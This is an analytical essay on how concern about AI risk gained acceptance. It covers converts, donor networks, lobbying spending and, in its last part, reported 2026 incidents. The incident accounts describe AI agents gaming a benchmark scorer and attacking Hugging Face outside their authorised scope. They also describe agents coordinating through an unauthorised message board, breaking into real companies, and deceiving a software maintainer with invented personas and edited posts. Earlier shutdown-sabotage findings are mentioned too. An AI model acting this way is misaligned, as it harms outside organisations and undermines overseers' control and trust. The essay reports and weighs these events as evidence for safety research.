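A change of mind is better evidence when the person gives a technical reason that others can check. Hinton gave one, and a critic can dispute whether storing facts efficiently amounts to intelligence. Amodei's second reason is also useful, because the behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face is directly relevant to whether AI can be controlled. Governments at Bletchley mostly repeated what their advisers had told them, so their signatures add very little evidence beyond the advisers' own views.

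A convert's change of mind also carries more weight if they gave something up for it. Hinton gave up a senior job, but at 75 he had a secure reputation and was free to retire. Coxon, at 27, probably gave up more, since NDTV reported that he left before his shares in Anthropic had vested. These sacrifices are good evidence that both men were sincere, but weaker evidence that they were right, because people also make sacrifices for false beliefs.

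The companies' sacrifices are harder to judge. OpenAI says that pausing training of its most capable models in September had "a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed training its next major model by at least six weeks, though UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model to research the next one's capabilities. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

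That gap could have an innocent explanation. Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would all be safer if they all slowed down, but each is tempted to continue while the others wait. A worried company would therefore want a law that binds its rivals too. But so would a market leader that wanted to protect its position, and Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on the stock market 11 days before Amodei's second essay. The call for a law fits both motives, so it is weak evidence of which is stronger. The six-week delay is better evidence because Anthropic's rivals didn't have to match it.

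The executives who agreed with Amodei within nine hours add little to his testimony because they had no time to investigate his argument for themselves. Altman may be an exception, since he said OpenAI had been discussing the question for weeks. More than 1,200 employees signed the July letter, but they worked at a handful of companies, read much the same research and often knew one another. Some had entered the field because they already feared AI. How far donors and friendships created that shared outlook is a separate question.

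### What Yudkowsky's critics have accepted

In a 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. Many people who now share Yudkowsky's concern don't share this conclusion, and someone could endorse almost all of the documents that marked the concern's acceptance without holding such a belief.

| Document | What it calls for | Could someone who puts catastrophe at 5% support it? |
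|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2015 | Research to make AI robust and beneficial | Yes |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Making the risk a global priority | Yes |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Tools for slowing down if necessary | Yes |
| Amodei's essays, September and November 2026 | Slower progress, outside checks and new laws | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, 2026 | A ban on AI too powerful to control | Yes |
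| Yudkowsky and Soares's book, 2025 | A halt, because building it would kill everyone | Not its argument |

Even the proposed ban doesn't depend on the strong claim. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might think no benefit is worth that risk, much as people would refuse to board an aircraft with the same chance of crashing. A politician's demand for drastic action is therefore weak evidence of how probable that politician thinks disaster is.

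Some AI researchers come close to Yudkowsky's position. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Both have much better standing in AI than Yudkowsky had in 2008, so the strong claim is no longer an outsider's view. It is still a minority view among the researchers who answered the surveys, and Amodei, who has done as much as anyone to bring the concern into government, believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

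## Did philanthropy and social networks produce the acceptance?

Some critics think money explains why concern about AI became respectable. In the strongest version of this view, a few rich people became convinced of the danger long before most experts did. They paid for the institutes that wrote up the argument, the conferences where AI researchers heard it, the forums and fellowships that drew in students, and the policy staff who took it to legislators. The people they paid knew one another and sometimes lived together. By 2023, a politician who wanted advice on AI risk could easily have gotten it from someone whose salary came from these donors. This didn't require anyone to lie, because researchers who believed in the danger could make a career of it, while those who didn't worked on something else and had little reason to write about it.

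### The donors

The Singularity Institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, depended on rich supporters from early on. Peter Thiel matched other people's donations in 2006 and 2007, and Live Forever Club, a hobbyist website, puts his foundation's total at more than $1.6 million. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* also lists the foundation as a donor. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $1.6 million from Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype. It also lists $3.4 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances, and $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Karnofsky ran.

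| Date | Donor or investor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–07 | Thiel | Singularity Institute | $300,000 in matching funds |
| January 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2021 | Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and others | Anthropic | $124 million (an investment) |
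| Since January 2024 | Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | Many groups working on advanced AI | More than $205 million |

Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy (2017) described its grant to OpenAI as the start of a partnership, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Later that year, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such relationships by default, which made the network harder for outsiders to see.

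Bordelon (2023) found, in the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that the foundation was also funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, trained fellows and helped them find posts lasting a year or two. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy was Horizon's first funder, and most of the fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology.

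Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, objected that the network was pushing for a licensing system that only large companies could cope with. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that Horizon was a separate organisation and denied that the foundation had a say in choosing or placing Horizon's fellows, according to The New American, a right-wing magazine that relayed the Politico story. Fortune (2023) called the influence covert, although Open Philanthropy publishes a database of its grants. Scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s, but this case was unusual because one foundation paid for so many of the advisers on a subject that most legislators had only just heard of.

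### A community with its own institutions

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (First Monday, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community keeps itself going. They treated it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own methods of producing knowledge. They analysed four of its activities to see how each one spreads the community's ideas and brings in members, but did not run a survey or an experiment.

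The first activity is online community-building, through web forums and career advice. A computer science student, for example, might join a reading group, work through Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, find the forums, and choose a job at an AI company because of what she read there. Forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon give people a reason to change careers now. Research papers turn the community's worries into technical problems that newcomers can work on, and prize competitions pay people to work on them. Each activity supplies people or material to the others, so the community can grow without persuading anyone who is not already interested.

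This is a convincing description of how someone comes to work on AI safety, but it is less useful for deciding whether the community is unusually prone to error, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth. Physicists also have reading groups, career advice, favourite problems and prizes. Prizes in AI safety don't always reward agreement. When Open Philanthropy held an essay contest on AI risk in 2023, one of its first prizes went to Quintin Pope, who had attacked an argument from Yudkowsky's institute. The notes to a podcast, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, go further than the paper and describe a community sustained by urgency that it generates itself. That may explain why its members feel hurried, but they would also feel hurried if the danger were real.

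Critics inside and near the field make more specific complaints. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who publish on their own forums, hire people they already know, and skip the journals and conferences where strangers would review their work. David Krueger, a professor who works on AI safety, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They told him they were too busy, didn't know how to write such papers, and already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. University researchers complain that newcomers to one branch of the field keep rediscovering existing methods.

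The most serious complaint came from a group of scientists who criticised papers reporting that AI systems scheme against their users. They pointed out that most of these papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed that very powerful AI was near. People with that belief may see scheming where an outsider would see a program making errors. The scientists compared this to research on ape language fifty years ago, when people who hoped apes could talk read too much into their signs. They took the danger seriously and wanted better experiments.

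Some of the insularity is innocent, because many university researchers considered the subject fringe until recently, and people who worked on it had to find colleagues and money elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers of all kinds now post papers before peer review, because review takes months and reviewers are often overworked. To the field's credit, Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which published the criticism. But a field that avoids outsiders can't offer them the best evidence for its conclusions, which would be that people with no stake in those conclusions had tried and failed to refute them.

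Donors can also influence which dangers people mean by "AI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start from the simple view that the field includes any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and find that researchers and organisations in the field often talk as though it were narrower. Someone who works on biased hiring software may be preventing harm without receiving one of these grants.

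### Did the companies plan it?

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, blames AI companies more than the donors. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, he contrasts AI executives with the tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives draw attention to a future catastrophe so that politicians will worry less about harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and deepfakes. He thinks this also lets the companies present themselves as the only ones able to control what they have built.

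Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. Musk and other executives signed the pause letter of March 2023, but none of them paused. At the time, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril says that earlier documents from the Commission and the US government did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI.

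That last claim is too strong. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House published in October 2016, did mention the fear that superintelligent machines might drive humanity to extinction, though it concluded that the idea should have little effect on policy. The pause letter is also a poor example of an industry plot, since a nonprofit organised it and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Kayser-Bril has no evidence that the companies coordinated, and thinks it more likely that each noticed how well the story worked.

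That weaker version is plausible. An executive can believe a warning and also enjoy what it does for the company, and the focus on extinction may well have drawn some attention away from other problems. But Altman and Legg had voiced the fear years before there was an AI Act to weaken. If the aim was to avoid regulation, it was also odd that Amodei later asked for a law that would let regulators block his products.

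### Did the money come before the belief?

If donors produced the acceptance, their money should have arrived before people changed their minds, and most of those who did should have received it. The evidence fits these predictions badly for senior scientists and rather better for governments.

| Person | When he began to warn or changed his mind | Money from these donors |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | 2013–14 | About $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy for his centre at Berkeley in 2016 |
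| Karnofsky | By 2016 | None needed; he decided where Open Philanthropy's money went |
| Scott Aaronson | Before June 2022 | A job at OpenAI, afterwards |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | Most of a $2.4 million grant to Montreal researchers in 2017 went to him and his colleagues |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2023 | None publicly known |

Only Bengio's group had a grant first, and for about six years afterwards he still thought other problems were more pressing. Hinton is the hardest to explain this way, because he was rich, famous and leaving his job. Russell's grant came after his warnings, and Open Philanthropy's large grants came after Karnofsky changed his mind. Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute followed the open letter that many AI researchers signed in January 2015. In each of these cases belief attracted the money. The idea is also much older than the donors. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting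 AI Safety* traces it back to Norbert Wiener's 1960 essay.

Technical progress fits the dates better than philanthropy does. The Singularity Institute had Thiel's support by 2006, but the AAAI panel was still unconvinced in 2009. Selman's colleagues and Bengio changed their minds only after AI systems had improved. But progress in AI also encouraged donors, so funding and acceptance may have grown together without either causing the other.

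In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, put a large amount of money into AI safety and related causes. FTX went bankrupt that November and his fund closed. If acceptance had depended on a steady flow of money, it should have faltered in 2023, but Hinton's resignation, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit all came that year. This is only a rough test, because Open Philanthropy was still making grants and earlier grants had already paid to train people and build organisations.

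In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the median estimate of the risk stayed at 5% between 2016, before most of the large grants, and 2023, but many more researchers came to want society to give safety research priority. This roughly fits the idea that donors made the subject respectable without making it seem more dangerous, although progress in AI could also have caused the rise in support. Open Philanthropy also helped pay for the surveys, so they aren't independent of the donors.

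Funding an unusual idea doesn't guarantee that anyone will accept it. Thiel also gave more than $1 million to the Seasteading Institute, which wants to build self-governing cities on the ocean, but few governments or experts have taken much interest. Though this is only one case, it suggests that an idea needs more than funding to gain acceptance.

### If the money had gone elsewhere

Tuna and Moskovitz could easily have spent the money on something else. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that they had given away more than $4 billion by late 2025, with the largest share going to global health, including malaria prevention. Suppose they, Tallinn, Thiel and Musk had all ignored AI risk.

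Without donors, Hinton would probably still have been alarmed by the language models of 2023, and newspapers would still have reported it. But few people would have been ready to advise ministers on what to do next. Governments would have had fewer specialists to hire for their safety institutes, and companies fewer outside groups to test their models. Good's call in 1970 for an association to study the subject had come to nothing, and the warning might have remained, as it was then, a remark that eminent people occasionally made. Donors therefore probably account for much of the speed and organisation of the official response, but for less of the scientists' alarm.

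The donors' largest effect may have been on AI itself. Thiel and Tallinn were early investors in DeepMind, Musk helped to start OpenAI, and Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic when, as Tuna told Forbes India, it wasn't obvious that such companies would ever be profitable. If these companies had started later or not at all, the systems that changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds might also have come later. The donors may therefore have helped to produce the acceptance partly by speeding up the AI development they feared.

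### What funding does to an endorsement

None of this shows whether advanced AI would escape control. Rejecting the warning because Tallinn funded it would be the genetic fallacy. Foundations also funded much of the research behind modern wheat, and that research succeeded. But funding does make an endorsement weaker evidence.

Grants and friendships can produce more endorsements of concern about AI risk while making each one weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher who looks into AI risk would endorse the concern 30% of the time if it were well founded and 5% of the time if it were not. An endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 6. Now suppose that grants and friendships lead another 20 researchers in every 100 to endorse the concern, whether or not it is well founded. The figures become 50% and 25%, and the ratio falls to 2. By Bayes' rule, an observer who started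 at 2% would move to about 11% after an endorsement without these influences, but only to about 4% with them. The ratio is still above 1, so an endorsement from someone with a grant remains slight evidence for the concern and never becomes evidence against it.

Social ties create a separate problem, because people who read the same forums and share houses are likely to make the same mistakes. A standard formula from statistics gives the size of the discount:

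effective number of endorsements = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, each person errs independently of the others. If r is 1, they all make the same error. The formula comes from averaging. Suppose everyone estimates the risk, and each estimate has an error with variance v, a measure of how widely it scatters. The average of n independent estimates has a variance of v/n. Correlated errors don't cancel as well, so the variance of the average is larger:

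v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The effective number is the number of independent estimates whose average would be equally accurate.

With 1,000 endorsements and r = 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9, so they count as about 10 independent ones. At r = 0.01, they count as about 91. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, however many people sign. At r = 0.1, the first 100 endorsements count as about 9.2 independent ones, and the next 900 add only about 0.7.

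Nobody knows r for the people who have endorsed concern about AI. It is the correlation between their mistakes, which nobody can measure until the truth is known. How often they agree can't be used instead, because people who are all correct also agree. Both values above are small for correlations, yet their effects differ ninefold, so it would be a mistake to pick one and conclude that the letter signed by more than 1,200 AI company employees counts as only ten signatures.

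A layperson can use the formula to decide where to look for better evidence. If 1,000 endorsers count as about 10 because of their ties, then adding 10 people with no ties to them or to one another would double that to about 20. One expert from another country who has never taken a grant from these donors and worked through the argument alone would add more than another hundred endorsers from Berkeley. The same arithmetic applies to a list of sceptics who all work for the same few investors.

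### The money against regulation

Donors and companies that want less regulation of AI have organised too. Leading the Future, a network of political committees launched in August 2025, supports light national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna are among its largest donors. Its main opponent, Public First, supports stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's political arm raised.

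| Spender | What it wants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national rules | $125 million raised; at least $54 million spent on the 2026 midterms |
| Public First | Stricter rules | $80 million raised; more than $63 million spent on the midterms |
| Meta's political committees | Influence over AI policy in the states | $65 million announced |
| Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, federal lobbying | Varies by company and bill | About $5.8 million from July to September 2026 |

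The midterm figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First supplied its own total. The Meta figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). A tracker that Stan cites counted $79 million of AI spending across 68 congressional seats, so the totals depend on what each count includes.

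On these figures, the committees that wanted stricter rules outspent Leading the Future in the midterms. That contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) quotes him as saying that all the money is on the side of no regulation. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to political causes over the whole election cycle, but that total includes gifts that may have had nothing to do with AI.

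The money achieved less than either side had hoped. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against Alex Bores, who had helped to write New York's AI safety law. Public First spent more for him than Leading the Future spent against him, but he lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. After that race, OpenAI employees protested and Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million. Leading the Future supported 48 candidates and 41 won, but many held safe seats and would have won anyway.

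Lobbying is harder to assign to a side. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, put the three companies' spending for July to September at $7.5 million, while their own filings add up to $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting rules. The watchdog counted about $37 million since the beginning of 2024. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* reports that Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), thinks companies are trying both to deter regulation and to win government support. But Anthropic lobbied on export controls and child safety, and the filings don't show what position it took on each bill.

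People who pay to prevent regulation don't necessarily think AI is safe. Brockman paid for Leading the Future's campaigns and then co-wrote OpenAI's essay on keeping people in control. The network's advertisements mostly avoid AI and talk about jobs or immigration, so they could hardly have persuaded voters that the danger is imaginary. Two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. They were probably more worried about jobs and data centres than about losing control of machines.

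The donors who worry about AI now also have a stake in its success. Forbes India estimated Moskovitz and Tuna's share of Anthropic at $500 million in November 2025. They had moved it into a nonprofit earlier that year, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Coefficient Giving also supports Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant and was one of the groups OpenAI asked to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

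Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied up in AI, and asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Much of the funding for AI safety research would disappear, along with funding for AI development. This financial connection could make safety researchers gentler with the companies, which is the opposite of the bias that critics of AI alarm usually describe.

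## What the events of 2025 and 2026 confirm and what they leave untested

For most of its history, the argument about AI risk concerned machines that nobody had built. In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations without anyone asking them to, and the people who ran the agents published accounts. Readers can use those accounts to check the early warnings without relying on who believed or funded them. But the warnings contained many separate claims, and the events are much more relevant to some than to others.

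### What OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks could not be solved within the rules.

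Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how an agent with an impossible task found a place on OpenAI's network where it could leave messages, and asked other agents for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents whose time was nearly up, for experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks.

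The agents had worked out the hidden strings on the first night. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have earned full marks without the attack by submitting the strings they already had.

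Investigators can say this much about motives because the models write out their reasoning as they work. Many agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds. One noted that it was "outside intended scope" and went on anyway, because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few declined to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data, on the grounds that this would be manipulative, although it had itself found the way into Hugging Face. None tried to alert a human. (Words such as "hoped" and "concluded" describe this written reasoning, which may not capture everything that caused the behaviour.)

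OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) agrees with Wijk and colleagues on the main facts but puts more emphasis on agents looking for answers to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classed about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records. Nobody had time to check the classifications closely, so little can be concluded from the disagreement. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score.

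OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common, and training reinforced them. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased, and OpenAI thinks these grew out of exercises that taught its models to work together. The agents also rarely gave up. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

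Wijk and colleagues acknowledge serious limits to their outside investigation. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they had only six days there, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. The transcripts were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done anything worse.

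### Break-ins at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its model Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Because of a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the tests, Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

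The three versions of Claude involved behaved differently. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was attacking was real but continued the attack. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. Early on it had noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. An unreleased newer model broke into a company's application, then worked out that the target was real and stopped.

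Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which what a model does differs from what its makers want. That judgment is reasonable for Mythos 5, whose own reasoning had led it to a false belief. It is harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which concluded in only two of its four runs that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic was also judging its own product, so METR's planned review would be better evidence.

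The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks. In ten, agents acted against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI concluded that nobody had told the agent to deceive, and that the deception was a by-product of its persistence with the task.

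Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 in which AISI used Mythos 5, a rate of about 21%. The other was among the 35 in which it used GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates aren't reliable because the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

Milder misbehaviour is common. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI found that every model it tested on hacking tasks sometimes tried to cheat by taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

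### How much the test conditions explain

Sceptics can point out that all these break-ins happened in tests of hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards off. Anthropic gave its models false information. AISI's instructions were wrong in some runs and led the agent to think no permitted solution existed. OpenAI adds that AISI never told the agents what they could use the internet for. A person hired to attack a simulated company might also attack the wrong one after such a briefing.

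OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings it uses for ChatGPT. It also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it had already improved its monitors with the incident in mind. Both are good reasons not to expect such behaviour from a consumer chatbot.

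They don't explain the behaviour away. In some of AISI's runs, the agent went beyond its permitted limits even though it had the instructions for solving the task properly. OpenAI's agents had begun leaving messages for one another during training in May, well before the ExploitGym test. One OpenAI team noticed in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant it was. Precautions work, and leading developers had left them off, which gives the modest claim some support.

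The other sceptical reading is that the agents meant no harm. In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that they might not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts that investigators published a month later contradict Fortune's suggestion, since many agents wrote that what they were doing was out of scope. Carreira's point stands. When Hugging Face locked them out, some of the remaining agents waited for access to return.

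But the early warnings predicted machines that would do harm while pursuing some other goal, without malice. Yudkowsky wrote in his chapter on AI as a global risk, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you." The danger he described is a machine that has other uses for our atoms. Omohundro's chess robot resists its operator only because it is trying to win games. An agent that breaks into a company to improve its test score is a small example of what both men described.

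The absence of lasting hostile aims matters more for the strong claim. An agent whose goal ends with its test has no reason to work against people for years. OpenAI's agents did pass projects on. The one that started the message board gave its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, but what it passed on was a plan for cheating on a benchmark.

It is also unclear whether newer models behave better. Anthropic's newest was the only one of its three to stop, but the company warns that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol and drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. That same month, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier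 OpenAI models. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. Both reports can be true, because Astra could behave better than Sol in the everyday staff work that OpenAI simulated and worse with its hacking filters off, as in AISI's tests.

### AI's share of AI research

The prediction that AI would speed up AI research has begun to come true, at least according to the companies' own figures. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, a person still had to intervene in more than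 half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the intern completed successfully.

Yet Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration. This is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose that AI finished its 26% of the work instantly, while the other 74% took people as long as before:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

AI would have to take over half the work to double the speed in this way. The true gain could be smaller, because the work AI does under supervision still takes time, or larger, if AI also helps people with the rest.

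An intelligence explosion needs more than a speed-up. Each gain has to produce another at least as large. A paper by Cunningham and colleagues from September 2026 takes up the question of whether such feedback loops sustain themselves, and a simple series shows why so much depends on the answer. Suppose that AI tools bring progress forward by one month, that the better tools which result bring it forward by a further r months, and that each later gain is again r times the one before:

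total gain = 1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r) months, if r is less than 1

The total is two months if r is 0.5 and ten months if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the gains continue until something runs short, such as chips or time for experiments. r can't be inferred from the share of work that AI leads, because that share could reach 100% with r still below 1 if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the machines improved.

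### Claim by claim

The verdicts below apply to the claims roughly as the early warners made them, on the evidence available by early December 2026.

| Early claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems will pursue goals in ways their makers did not intend | Supported | AISI found attempts to cheat in every model it tested on hacking tasks |
| AI systems will act outside their authorised scope | Supported | Break-ins reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, all during tests |
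| Almost any goal will lead them to gather resources and resist shutdown | Mixed | Agents collected access and passwords, but some gave up their own runs |
| AI will speed up AI research | Supported | Companies' own figures; no sustained doubling |
| The speed-up will feed on itself | Untested | Nobody has shown that each gain produces one as large |
| A small team with little computing power could build advanced AI | Contradicted | Leading models need enormous computing power |
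| One project will suddenly leap ahead of all the others | Untested | Rivals have stayed close, but no AI has yet redesigned itself unaided |
| Powerful nanotechnology by 2010, superhuman AI by 2020 | Contradicted | Neither arrived |
| A dangerous system will hide its aims until nobody can stop it | Untested | Known deceptions served the task at hand |
| Advanced AI will cause human extinction | Untested | No system has come close to being able to |

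The evidence for Omohundro's prediction is mixed. Of the 100 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled, 66 showed an interest in getting generally useful infrastructure or passwords, much as he had predicted. But others agreed to experiments that would end their own runs. One reasoned that the scorer would fail it anyway and concluded "Sacrifice rational". Omohundro's reasoning is consistent with this, since a robot with no more games to win gains nothing by staying on, but it doesn't explain why the agent would help strangers whose tasks differed from its own.

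Direct evidence on whether models resist shutdown is also divided. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research reported that some OpenAI models had sabotaged a script meant to switch them off before they finished a set of maths problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the models complied once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing. This looks more like confusion about instructions than a drive to survive, though a confused model may be just as hard to switch off.

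The size of Anthropic's share sale suggests that AI work takes a lot of money, and even small teams can need expensive computing. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days, mostly to read what the agents had written.

A sudden leap by one project looks less likely than it did in 2008. AISI compared leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. In hacking ability, recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. This rapid catching up fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's. But Yudkowsky expected the leap only once an AI could redesign itself, so his forecast has not strictly failed. Critics can fairly object that no amount of gradual progress could disprove such a forecast.

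Aaronson had hoped that AI systems with hidden aims would make clumsy attempts at deceit first, and that people would catch them. The clumsy attempts did come first, but people were slow to catch several. Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in April, and the company found it in late July. Neither of the two victims the company had reached by then had noticed. Nobody has found a system that conceals its aims well, but that is only weak reassurance, because such a system would look the same as one with nothing to conceal.

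### Who says the warnings were right

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" showing that capable agents can get round technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, uses the same phrase in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), and adds that it might be the last warning people get. Axios reports that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, told his staff to remember the "first true AI safety incident". All three describe something close to the modest claim. The attack can't confirm Cotra's addition, because it is a forecast about later systems.

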